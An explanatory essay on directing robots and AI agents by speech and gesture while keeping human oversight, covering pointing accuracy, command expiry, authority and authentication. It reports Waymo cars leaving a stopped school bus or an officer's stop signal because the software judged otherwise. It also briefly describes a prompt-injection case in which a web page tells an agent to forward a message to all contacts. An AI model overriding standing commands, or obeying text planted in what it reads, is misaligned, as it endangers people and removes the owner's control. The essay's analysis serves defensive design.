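# Gesture and speech as control channels for robots and AI agents: acting on subtle cues without losing oversight

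## What gesture and speech commands are, and what oversight requires

People can direct a robot with speech and hand gestures. For example, someone in a kitchen might point towards a shelf of eight jars and say "bring me that one" to a robot across the room. Speech and pointing are control channels, which are routes by which a person's signals change what the system does. A button is also a control channel, and so is gaze if the robot has a camera that can follow the eyes.

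The sentence and the outstretched arm are explicit commands, because the person produces both to direct the robot. The person may also stare at one jar, or wince as the robot's hand drifts left. These are implicit cues, which reveal what the person wants but are not meant as commands. A robot that uses them can sometimes fetch the right jar when the words and the arm alone don't make clear which one the person wants.

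Researchers disagree about how to distinguish explicit from implicit communication. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) collects the competing definitions. Some researchers define explicit communication as deliberate and implicit communication as something that accompanies ordinary behaviour. Others also require an explicit signal to be unambiguous. Campos and Adorno themselves define explicit signals as those the receiver can interpret directly, and implicit signals as those that require subjective inference. They had in mind cases that are hard to classify, such as a smile, which can be partly deliberate because people adjust their facial expressions when they know someone is watching. *Invisible Strings* (2026), a study of what robot designers can learn from puppetry, allows for a spectrum between the two. It classifies a look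 that points something out as explicit and other gaze as implicit.

The intention test is the useful one for oversight, even in awkward cases. If a robot knocks a jar onto someone's foot, people will ask whether anyone told it to reach there, and the answer depends on what a person intended. Someone who says "that one" while pointing loosely has clearly given an order, even though interpreting it takes a lot of inference. But a robot cannot observe intention directly, so it has to estimate whether a movement was a command before it can work out which command it was.

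### How little an instruction carries

Picking one jar out of eight equally likely ones takes three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), or three yes-or-no answers. People often supply less. If someone points and two neighbouring jars remain equally likely, the gesture has carried two bits, and the robot can get the third by asking one yes-or-no question.

The movement needs far more information than the instruction provides. Suppose the robot's arm has seven joints and takes a new eight-bit target angle for each of them ten times a second. A ten-second reach then uses 5,600 bits. Most of these bits don't matter, because thousands of slightly different paths would all bring the jar. But a few determine important things, such as whether the arm swings over a hot stove, how fast it moves near a child, and what happens to the glass in front of the jar. The instruction covers none of this, so the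 robot has to fill it in from defaults, training or a guess.

People rely on the robot to fill in what a command leaves out. *NatSGLD* (Shrestha, Zha and colleagues, 2025) records 1,143 commands that 18 participants gave to a simulated kitchen robot in speech and gesture. The participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden operator controlled it (a Wizard-of-Oz study). In one command, a participant said "cut that into pieces" while pointing at a potato. According to the paper, people name the critical step and assume that common sense will supply the rest, such as picking up a knife. An expert translated what each command implied into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and in what order. The formula for the potato covers moving it from the counter to the cutting board, taking the knife, and holding on until the potato is in pieces. It has no term for speed or for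 where the person's fingers are.

Sometimes people omit the target. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 12 people requested shelves from a robotic wall with three movable columns, again controlled by a hidden operator. When participants could use only their voices, they did not specify the column in 38% of requests for a new shelf and 70% of commands to adjust one. The operator used their gaze, their posture and what had just happened to work out which column they meant.

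### From signal to movement

A robot has to complete several stages before it acts on a gesture or spoken command. It has to *detect* the signal, which includes telling a pointing arm from a stretching one, and *attribute* it to a person, which can be difficult in a kitchen with three people and a radio. *Grounding* links the word or gesture to a particular object, place or action, such as "that one" to the fourth jar. *Intent inference* estimates the goal behind the behaviour, since someone who asks for a jar probably wants it in the hand, upright and closed. The robot then has to *decide* whether its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible meanings, is firm enough to act on, or whether to ask or wait. It should *act* only after making that decision.

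Errors accumulate across the stages. If each of the four stages before the decision were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and context can correct some of them. For example, a sloppy gesture does no harm if only one jar is within reach.

Even a perfectly detected gesture can be ambiguous. Participants in the robotic-wall study held out an arm with the palm facing the wall, and Gonzalez and colleagues counted four meanings for this gesture: a moving shelf should stop, an empty shelf should retract, a new shelf should appear near the palm, and a low shelf should rise towards the arm. The operator could tell these apart because they knew the task. A machine that mistook a signal to stop for a signal to rise would keep moving the shelf towards the person trying to stop it.

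### From "Put-That-There" to models that take in the whole scene

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes the ancestor of these systems, a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user moved coloured shapes around a wall-sized display by speaking and pointing. The user sat in front of the display with a position sensor strapped to one wrist. The speech recogniser held at most 120 words and accepted up to five in a sentence, so a spoken command could carry at most about 35 bits. When the user said "create a blue square there", the program waited for the word "there" and took the location from where the arm was pointing at that moment. Bolt called the word a "voice button". The user could also say "put that there" without knowing what the object was called.

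Bolt's program already filled in what the user left out. If the user didn't give a size for a square, the program made it medium, and the programmer had set the distance that "to the right of" meant. As feedback, a white cross marked where the user's arm was pointing, and an object briefly lost its colour when the user addressed it. Mistakes were easy to fix, since the user could move the shape again. *Put-that-there*, an account of the same project by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, starts from the assumption that speech recognition would never be fully accurate. It describes a system that asked the user aloud about ambiguous input.

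Later engineers built many such systems from separate recognisers for speech, hands and perhaps gaze, and combined the results using hand-written rules or probability models. This combining is called fusion, and the section on working out which object or place is meant discusses it. Keeping the recognisers separate helps oversight because an engineer can inspect what each one produced and find the one that went wrong.

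Newer systems merge many of these steps. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this shift to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model with image input that it had trained to generate robot actions. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself and could adapt it to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples (Google DeepMind, 2026).

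General-purpose models have since begun to do the job too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford in which Astra directs a humanoid robot by calling on a library of reusable movement skills, with no trained VLA in between. In one demonstration, the robot used stored images to locate a drawer, took out medicine that had been out of its view and handed it over, though slowly enough that the team sped up the video. This design should at least leave a list of skill calls that a person can read, whereas a VLA may leave no readable record of which jar it took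 "that one" to mean.

A model that receives the whole scene may still not use the part that matters. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki et al., 2026) describes the standard VLA as a function that produces the next few actions from the camera images, the robot's current state and a text prompt. The function has no separate input for who spoke, and it receives a pointing arm only as pixels. In *GIVE* (Liu, Li et al., 2026), a person pointed at one of several objects, and a version of the VLA π0.5 moved towards the correct one in 14 of 30 trials. The count rose to 26 when the researchers drew the hand's skeleton and a line extending from the index finger onto the camera image, and added a VLM's written description of the gesture.

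Verbal instructions are also unreliable. With kinds of objects absent from its training, Yanagida and colleagues' robot succeeded every time when the user marked the target, but 16.7% of the time from words alone. The user marked the target by clicking on the robot's camera image, which is far more precise than pointing across a room, so the result is stronger evidence that words work poorly than that pointing works well. Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that π0.5 turned on a stove in a standard set of test tasks 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove", but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Cui had a language model rewrite each instruction under ten to twenty rules before the VLA received it. This raised success on one set of tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%, but it means the robot acts on wording the user did not give.

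### What oversight requires

Overseeing a robot or an AI agent requires that people can direct it, know what it is about to do, stop it, and trace afterwards whose signal it acted on. A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a robot may fetch the right jar every time but give no sign beforehand of which one it will take. Another may stop when someone presses a button, but its records may not show which of two pointing guests it was following.

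The related idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis. The paper argues that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. It then sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

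The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies without error, but does so by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Cui's stove fails in the opposite way, because its behaviour flips when the person uses a synonym, even though their reason stays the same.

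Tracing, their other condition, requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where no one meets both demands, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible, and the commander accepts the responsibility but overrates the weapon. The same could happen with a household robot if the manufacturer's engineers know at what distance pointing becomes unreliable but the owner, who would take the blame, does not.

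The four-part definition overlaps with this account without matching it. A robot that people can direct tracks their reasons, at least those behind the command. Knowing and stopping matter because tracking is never perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must settle for a reasonable threshold of reliability. They do not require that the person nearest the machine be able to stop it. Road planners could keep self-driving cars under meaningful control by giving them separate lanes, and the reasons a system tracks may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the user's. Tracing requires more than a good log. A record that a guest pointed at the fourth jar identifies whose signal the robot acted on, but the guest may not have understood what the robot might do.

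*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, such as braking now, from distal reasons, which are broader and further off, such as getting home safely. A self-driving car can respond faultlessly to the first kind and still fail the second. A short command like "Bring me that one" conveys a proximal reason. Most of what it leaves out is distal, such as the fact that the baby is asleep or that a guest is allergic to nuts.

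Baum and colleagues write mainly about AI agents that have no body. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of them fall on her students, which she would never have wanted. Approving every action herself would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to protect what she cares about. They propose that she set purposes, limits and conditions for handing back control before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting what it did. A robot's owner could do the same with a standing rule about hot stoves. Baum and colleagues argue philosophically and do not settle how well ordinary people would write such rules. They also keep live intervention as a complement, so a working stop signal is still needed, as a later section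 discusses.

### Easier to direct, harder to account for

A robot can get more than its three bits of information if the person says more or if it infers more from the person. Saying more takes effort, which people avoid. For people to control such a system naturally, it may have to take actions they never explicitly commanded, which Gonzalez and colleagues call a bit of a paradox. Their participants tended to say they wanted a high level of control, but then left out the context that control depends on.

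Some of the 20 designers and architects in their earlier workshops objected to this trade-off. One did not want the wall to predict anything, in case it predicted wrongly. Participants accepted automation more readily where its effects were temporary and reversible. That seems the right place to draw a line, since a shelf in the wrong column can be moved back in a few seconds, but an injury from a shelf hitting someone can't be undone. A human read the cues in the study, so it gives good evidence that people give away enough information for another person to work with, but much weaker evidence that a machine could do as well.

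The gain in performance may be modest, too. Campos and Adorno compared purely explicit communication with a mixture of explicit and implicit, using a virtual agent and then a humanoid robot. The mixture did not significantly change how long the tasks took, and it affected the number of errors only on the harder task. Participants did rate the agents as more acceptable, sociable and transparent, but the agents also sent implicit signals of their own, such as raised eyebrows, so the ratings can't be attributed entirely to reading the person's cues. The transparency rating may also be misleading, because a person can feel that they understand a system better while the record of what they told it becomes less complete.

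Gonzalez and colleagues imagine a wall whose sensors detect that someone carrying a bag keeps glancing at a high shelf. The system becomes more confident that the person wants to fetch something, and offers to help. If it lowered the shelf instead of offering, the shelf might hit somebody else. If the person had pointed and said "bring that down", investigators would have a spoken command and a gesture that the person could confirm. But if the system acted on glances alone, the person could truthfully say they hadn't asked for anything, and investigators would have only a probability computed from eye movements.

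## Deciding whose signal counts and how long it holds

Spoken and gestured commands are easier to account for than glances, but a machine can read one correctly and still cause an accident. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, obeyed an officer's directions. Something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed.

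Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on 19 November 2026 to make its cars respond better when police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand at intersections. It announced the recall the next day. Waymo had finished installing the remedy, a software update, on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, running the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

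Rivers also reports that the robotaxis failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer signalled it to, then moved off once it could no longer see the officer. Claims Journal does not explain what the car hit or how the update changed its behaviour, so the software fault is an inference.

Several faults could explain what happened. The software may have applied the stop signal only while the cameras could see the officer's hand. Or it may have lost track of the officer. Driving software usually follows a person by linking each new detection to earlier ones, and drops the person from its records after enough missed detections. An officer who stepped out from behind a bus would then count as a new pedestrian who had not signalled. Or the software may have kept a record of both the officer and the stop signal, but given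 more weight to a green light. A better camera would not fix any of these faults, and each needs a different repair.

### When a command expires

A designer has to decide whether a hand signal to stop lapses when the signaller disappears from view or holds until someone lifts it. The case for holding is strong when the disappearance is short. Suppose a traffic officer stops a self-driving car for an ambulance or a line of schoolchildren, and a bus then drives between the officer and the car. The reason for stopping is still there. The officer may not realise that the car has lost sight of the signal, and may already have waved other traffic through because the car had stopped.

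Losing sight of a traffic officer for a few seconds should matter little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an officer's stop signals last a minute on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. The probability that a signal still holds after the officer has been out of view for *t* seconds is then e^(−*t*/60). After five seconds behind a bus it is 92%, and after two minutes it is 14%. If moving off too early is 100 times as bad as waiting too long, the car should stay put until the probability drops below about 1%, which takes just over four and a half minutes.

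If a car must hold until someone lifts the stop signal, it may wait indefinitely. The traffic lights may come back on and the officer may drive away without releasing it. The car may also miss the officer's wave to go because the bus is blocking its view. Waiting is not always safe, since a stopped car can block a fire engine.

Letting a command lapse as soon as the signaller disappears is simple and never leaves a car obeying someone who has left. It is also the right rule for permission to do something risky. If an officer beckons a car through a red light and then vanishes behind a lorry, the car should no longer count on the officer to hold back the cross traffic. Permission to go should therefore lapse quickly when the car loses sight of the signaller, while an order to stop should persist. In both cases the car waits, unless it is already in the middle of the junction, where waiting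 may be the worst option.

A fixed time limit is easy to test and to explain afterwards. But a ten-second limit is too short for a funeral procession and too long for a gap in traffic, and the officer can't know what limit the manufacturer chose. The designer could instead tie the command to its purpose, so that a stop ends when the ambulance has passed or the officer has left and the lights work again. This is probably closest to what a careful driver does, but the software must infer why the officer gave the signal, and a wrong inference would release the car early.

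Expiry also matters for AI agents without bodies. A user might tell an agent not to delete any emails until she has checked the list. Hours later, the software condenses the conversation to save space, and the summary leaves out her instruction. Nobody lifted the order, but the agent can no longer see it, much as the car could no longer see the officer. One precaution is to store standing orders outside the conversation, along with who gave them, when, and what would end them. This record would also help anyone tracing whose signal the agent acted on.

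### A signal made by moving cars

Police can direct traffic with their cars as well as with hand signals. On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished its update, California Highway Patrol officers held a *traffic break* on northbound Interstate 280, keeping traffic behind their patrol cars to get debris off the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video shot from the front row of the traffic. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo moved back into its lane.

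In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Hogan found this confusing the first time but slowed down anyway, assuming the police did not want anyone to pass. The officers weave to direct drivers, so by the intention test this is an explicit command, even though a driver who has never seen one has to infer what it means.

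Software built to look for raised palms and stop signs can miss a traffic break. A route planner may also treat the space between two patrol cars as free road because nothing solid is in it. The video doesn't show whether the Waymo gave up because its software recognised the traffic break or because a patrol car was in the way. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Potter, so the officers controlled the robotaxi only by where they put their cars.

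That worked with several patrol cars present, but Hogan has seen a single trooper hold back six lanes. One car can do that only if the drivers behind it cooperate. A robotaxi that drove past the trooper could reach people working on a road they believed was closed.

Waymo's trouble with construction zones has a different cause. Hogan treats the November recall as one, but a company statement in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, confirms that Waymo filed two that day. The other recall covers cars that entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when the cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, attributes similar behaviour to software that put avoiding other hazards first or failed to recognise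 the construction zone. Cones stay in place and mean the same thing to every driver, so the software has to recognise them and give them enough weight, but it doesn't have to work out who is signalling, to whom, or for how long.

### Whether the command is for this machine

Before a machine works out what a signal means, it has to detect the addressee, which means estimating whether the signal is for this machine. A traffic break applies to everyone behind it, but an officer's palm at a junction may apply to one lane, or to a cyclist just in front of the car. Bolt's "Put-That-There" room largely avoided the problem because its one user wore the sensor, whereas a kitchen robot with an open microphone picks up everyone's speech.

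Most of the speech a robot hears is meant for someone else, which makes even a good command detector unreliable. Suppose the robot hears 2,000 sentences a day, 20 of which are commands for it. A detector that catches 95% of those commands and wrongly accepts 1% of the other sentences will accept 19 commands and about 20 stray remarks, so more than half of what it accepts will be mistakes. The designer could make the detector stricter, so that it accepts only 0.1% of the other sentences but catches only 80% of the commands. The robot would then act on about two stray remarks a day and miss four commands.

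The robot's name, or another wake word, is a strong clue that someone is addressing the robot, and it leaves a clear record of this. But people also use the name when they talk about the robot, as in "Robbie broke a glass yesterday". They may forget to use it in an emergency, when they are most likely to just shout "stop". A push-to-talk button removes nearly all doubt about whom the speaker is addressing, but it occupies a hand, and people often choose speech to keep their hands free.

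Gaze and posture need no extra effort from the speaker. People tend to look at whoever they are talking to, so a robot with a camera can use the direction of a speaker's face as evidence that it is being addressed. This works less well with pointing, because someone who says "that one" may be looking at the object instead of the robot. People also look at a robot while discussing it with someone else. The content of a request can help when only the robot could carry it out, but "bring me the jar" could just as well be meant for a spouse.

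Combining these clues is safer than relying on any one of them, and the robot can use different thresholds for different commands. It should have better evidence that the speaker was addressing it before starting a blender, which could injure someone, than before fetching a jar, where a mistake is only a nuisance. A low threshold makes sense for the word "stop", because needless pauses usually do little harm. A later section covers how to build a stop signal that works in an emergency.

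### Who has the authority to command

Once a machine detects that someone is addressing it, it has to decide whether to obey them. Police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules, so a robotaxi that always put the traffic light first would fail at junctions where an officer is directing traffic. But Hogan asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer. Designers can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether the person has the authority to direct the car.

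| Evidence of authority | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Works for strangers, with no registration | Rain gear can cover it; a security guard's may look much like a police officer's |
| Role in the scene | Includes a volunteer directing cars around a crash | A prankster can stand in the same place and make the same gestures |
| Voice | Needs no equipment and leaves the hands free | Noise or a cold can change it, and relatives may sound alike |
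| Enrolled user | Links each command to a known person | Leaves out guests, temporary carers and ambulance crews |

Enrolling everyone with a right to direct traffic on public roads would be impractical. Uniforms are the natural starting point, but a car that obeyed only people in uniform would ignore a lorry driver who runs back from a crash to warn oncoming traffic. The driver has no legal authority but should probably still be able to make the car slow down. Enrolment is more practical at home, where the same few people give most of the commands and the robot can learn who they are.

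A person's authority should also depend on the command. A guest can ask for a glass of water but not for the contents of the medicine cabinet, and a child can ask for a toy but not for a lit stove. So the designer needs a list of which people may give which commands, instead of one list of approved users. Owners who write this list will leave gaps. For example, a babysitter who isn't on it may ask for a child's inhaler, and refusing that request would protect nobody.

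One way to reduce the damage is to accept cautious commands from almost anyone and require authority only for risky ones. A bystander or a child could make a robot stop or slow down but could not make it pick up a knife. Mistakes would then mostly cause harmless delays. On the road, though, anyone could hold a taxi in place by standing in front of it with a raised palm. This could frighten a passenger, and endanger them if the stranger meant harm. A car could therefore treat a stranger's stop signal differently from an officer's, for example by waiting briefly and then calling a human operator.

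A robot may hear a clear command from a television, such as an actor saying "bring me the knife" in a film, even though the television has no authority to give one. The robot could check whether the sound comes from where the television stands and whether a person nearby is moving their lips. Either check can fail, because a person may be standing next to the television, and the robot can't see the lips of someone shouting from the hallway. If the robot ignored every speaker it couldn't see, it would also ignore someone who had fallen behind the sofa and was calling for help.

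AI agents face a similar problem with text. An agent that reads a web page for its owner may find the sentence "forward this message to all your contacts". The owner did not write that command, so the agent should treat it as part of the page. This can be hard because a language model receives the owner's request and the page as text in the same input. The standard VLA has a related weakness, since it has no separate input for who spoke. In both cases, the designer has to label each signal with its source before the model sees it, and then make sure the model uses the label.

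### When commands conflict

Two people with authority over a robot can want different things. The simplest rule is to obey the latest command, which lets people correct themselves without any special procedure. But when two people disagree, the robot may switch back and forth between their commands mid-task, and the last command prevails whether or not it is right.

Ranking people avoids this. If a parent outranks a child, or an officer outranks a passenger, it is clear in advance who will prevail, which helps with tracing. But rank is a poor guide to who can see the danger. A parent who calls from upstairs to keep stirring the pan should not override a child in the kitchen who can see that a sleeve is about to catch fire.

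Another rule is to follow whichever command is more cautious. This works when two guests disagree about whether a robot should open a hot oven, but not when one officer at a junction waves a car out of an ambulance's way while another holds up a palm to stop it, because the car can cause harm by obeying either officer. The rule also gives everyone a veto, so a robot in a busy household might get little done.

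Sometimes a person's instruction conflicts with a rule the company set. Hogan asks what should happen if police direct a robotaxi onto a detour that leads to a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. The officer may not know about the ban, and the company doesn't know the road is blocked, so neither the instruction nor the rule should automatically take priority. The best answer may be for the car to stop somewhere safe and bring in a human operator who can speak to the officer.

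A machine's own goals can also override a command. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off while the bus's stop signal was still active because the software had determined that the cars might be in the way. Ranking people correctly would not have prevented this, because no one at the scene had told the cars to get out of the way. The designer therefore has to rank the machine's own goals alongside the signals it receives.

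Whichever rule the designer picks, the log should include the command the robot did not follow. If a robot follows one guest's command and injures another guest, a log of only the command it followed would make it look as though nobody had objected.

### Imitation and authentication

People can imitate voices, uniforms and gestures, so a signal that looks or sounds right does not prove who sent it. The usual safeguard is authentication, which checks that senders are who they appear to be. Authorisation is a separate step that determines what a sender may do. For example, a robot that is certain a voice belongs to a six-year-old must still decide whether six-year-olds may turn on the stove.

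A common form of authentication relies on a secret stored only on the sender's device. The machine sends the device a random number, the device computes a reply from the number and the secret, and the machine checks the reply. The number is new each time, so replaying a recorded reply doesn't work. A police force could in principle give officers such a device, letting them send a robotaxi a stop command that someone merely dressed as an officer couldn't.

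A digital command could also specify which junction it covers and when it expires, either when the officer releases it or at a set time if no release arrives. A bus between the officer and the car would then matter much less, because the car would not need to keep the officer's hand in view.

Police, firefighters and road crews from different places would all need compatible devices for sending authenticated digital commands, and someone would have to deactivate any that went missing. If a car accepted only digital commands, nobody could direct it when a device's battery ran out or when the only person at the scene was a passing nurse without one. Cars will therefore still have to accept hand signals. Authentication is most useful as extra evidence for commands that would be dangerous to obey if they were fake, such as an order to drive through a red light or unlock a door for a stranger.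 It matters less for an order to wait a few seconds, because obeying a fake one usually does little harm.

Authentication doesn't show that the sender intended the command the machine detected. For example, an authorized officer can make an ambiguous gesture, and an enrolled user can talk in their sleep.

### One voice and many machines

When one person directs a group of drones by voice, using a headset and a secure link, there is little doubt about who is speaking or that the speech is meant for the drones. It is harder to specify which drones should act. Choosing two drones out of twenty takes about 7.6 bits of information, because there are 190 possible pairs, and "you two, go round the back" supplies almost none of it. The operator could give each drone a name, but twenty names are hard to remember under pressure. Group commands such as "everyone on the left" are quicker to say, but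 they work only if the operator and the drones use the same boundary for "left".

The designer also has to choose where to interpret the speech. If each of twenty drones interpreted it independently and was right 98% of the time, all twenty would be right only 67% of the time. In the other third of cases, at least one drone would do something different from the rest. With a single central interpreter, all twenty would act on the same interpretation, but 2% of the time they would all make the same mistake. A central interpreter makes oversight easier because it can show the operator one interpretation to check before anything moves. It would be a poor choice if the drones had to act faster than anyone could read.

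An officer directs one robotaxi at a time, but if thousands run the same software, they all have any mistake in its rule for how long a stop signal lasts. Shared software also makes the mistake easier to fix, since Waymo could update the fleet without waiting for thousands of owners to visit a garage.

Expiry matters more when the machines are far away. If a hill blocks the radio link, each drone has to carry on, hover or return without hearing from the operator. Permission to go should lapse sooner than an order to stop, and by the same reasoning a drone that loses contact should give up any permission to use force but keep obeying orders about where not to fly. Military designers have a reason to resist this, because an enemy could then halt an attack by jamming the radio. But if permission persists after the link fails, an operator who changes their mind or notices civilians near the target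 has no way to call the drones back.

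## Working out which object or place is meant

Once a robot knows that a command is meant for it and that the speaker is allowed to give the command, it has to work out which object or place is meant. If someone says "Bring me that one," the robot has to rely mostly on the pointing gesture, which is rarely enough to identify the object. *Grammar Is a System That Characterizes Talk in Interaction*, a review article, describes detailed recordings by researchers at the University of Bielefeld in which pointing gestures seldom, if ever, singled out one object. A pointing gesture indicates a cone of space, and the listener has to reason about which object inside it the speaker could mean.

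### Why pointing is imprecise

People usually point by putting a fingertip on the line between their eyes and the target. Someone watching from the side tends to extend the line of the arm and finger instead, which can lead somewhere different. Suppose a person's eyes are 160 cm above the floor and their shoulder is at 135 cm, and they point at a jar 3 m away on a shelf 100 cm high. If their fingertip is 60 cm in front of them, it will be at a height of 148 cm. The line from their eyes through the fingertip hits the jar, but the line from their shoulder through the fingertip slopes upwards and passes a metre above it.

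*Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures* (Herbort, Krause and Kunde, 2020) tested whether this misunderstanding comes from the viewpoint or from the difference between pointing and interpreting. In virtual reality, 24 women controlled a virtual woman's pointing arm in one task and judged where she was pointing in the other. They did each task both through her eyes and from 3.5 m to her right. The viewpoint mattered much more than the task. Through the virtual woman's eyes, both the gestures and the judgements closely followed the line from eye to fingertip. From the side, both were closer to the line from shoulder to fingertip, although that line predicted height better than horizontal position.

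A robot nearly always watches from the observer's position, so if it learned to read gestures as human onlookers do, it would also learn their mistakes, which vary with distance. In *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, observers did not extend gestures in a straight line, and the distortion appeared mainly between the shortest distance and the longer ones. A robot should do better by modelling the line the person used to aim, but its camera has to see the person's eyes as well as their hand.

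Finding that line in ordinary images is hard. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) compared five ways of estimating it on a dataset of 4,221 examples of people pointing and speaking. A line from the eye to the wrist missed the target by 24.4° on average, and one from the shoulder to the wrist by 17.0°. The best method averaged the lines to the wrist from the eye, shoulder and elbow, and missed by 14.4°. The poor result for the eye line seems to conflict with Herbort and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that *LEGS-POMDP* used the wrist, which cameras detect more reliably than the fingertip but people don't line up with the target. Another may be that people often point casually, raising only a forearm.

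An angular error matters more when the target is further away, because the miss is roughly the angle in radians times the distance. An error of 0.044 radians, or 2.5°, is a miss of about 4 cm at 1 m, 13 cm at 3 m and 22 cm at 5 m. The best average error that He and colleagues report is 14.4°, which is a miss of 77 cm at 3 m, enough to span a shelf of jars.

Even the smaller error makes it hard to tell which of several closely spaced objects is meant. Suppose jars stand 10 cm apart in a long row 3 m away, and the sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 cm. The line will then pass closest to the intended jar only about 30% of the time.

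### Combining the arm with the words

One simple way to combine speech and gesture is to use the words to make a shortlist and the gesture to pick from it. GIRAF, the system presented in *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2023), does this. A language model works out which objects in view could be, say, a "tool", and the program picks the one closest to a straight line extending from the user's index finger. Eleven people used GIRAF to have a robot arm open one of 64 drawers or hand over tools that are hard to name. Their success rate was more than 70% higher than with a language-only system.

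GIRAF picks one object without estimating how likely each candidate is to be the one the person means. If one screwdriver is 4 cm from the line and another is 5 cm away, it picks the nearer one and keeps no record that the choice was close. It partly makes up for this by having the robot point its gripper at the object and ask whether it is the right one before picking it up.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) instead computes a probability for every candidate. The system takes a colour image with depth measurements, finds the person's eyes and index finger, and waits until the fingertip is nearly still. It then calculates the probabilities in four steps.

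First, it takes each 3D point *x* in the scene and asks how likely the observed finger direction *g* would be if the person were pointing at *x*:

p(*g* | *x*) = exp(−½ *z*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*z*) / (2π√|*C*|)

Here *z* is the angular gap between the finger's observed direction and its expected direction if *x* were the target. It has a sideways and a vertical component. The matrix *C* describes how large those gaps tend to be, and |*C*| is its determinant. The likelihood is high when the gap is small compared with the expected error.

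Lu and colleagues build *C* from three sources of error. The person may misjudge the target's direction (they use a standard deviation of 0.044 radians) or its distance (they use 4%), and the camera software may get the finger's direction wrong. The 0.044 comes from *Biases in Visual, Auditory, and Audiovisual Perception of Space* (Odegaard, Wozny and Shams, 2015), which studied how accurately people locate things they see and hear, not how accurately they point, so the estimate of 13 cm at 3 m is probably too low.

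The expected gap also grows as the hand gets closer to the target. If a cup is 80 cm from the eyes but only 20 cm from the fingertip, an error of 0.044 radians at the eye becomes about 0.18 radians, or 10°, at the finger. A cone of fixed width that suits a distant shelf would be too narrow for a table within reach.

Second, a VLM (GPT-5.6 Sol) takes the instruction and an image of the scene and draws a box around each object or region the person might mean. It gives each candidate *h* a confidence *c*(*h*) between 0 and 1. Another model traces each candidate's outline within its box, and the depth measurements turn the outline into a set of 3D points.

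Third, the system multiplies the VLM's confidence in a candidate by the pointing likelihood of the candidate's best-fitting point, *L*(*h*). Fourth, it divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to one:

*b*(*h*) = *c*(*h*) *L*(*h*) / Σₖ *c*(*k*) *L*(*k*)

This is Bayes' rule with the VLM's confidence used as the prior, the probability of each candidate before the system considers the gesture.

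Suppose someone says "bring me that jar" while pointing at a shelf 3 m away that holds a vase, a jar of honey and a jar of jam. The line from eye to fingertip passes through the vase, 13 cm from the honey and 26 cm from the jam. If the only error is the 13 cm spread, the honey is one standard deviation off the line and the jam is two. Their likelihoods relative to the vase are e^(−1/2) = 0.61 and e^(−2) = 0.14, since the other factors in the formula are about the same for all three and cancel.

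| Object | Pointing likelihood | VLM confidence | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Honey | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Jam | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 16% |

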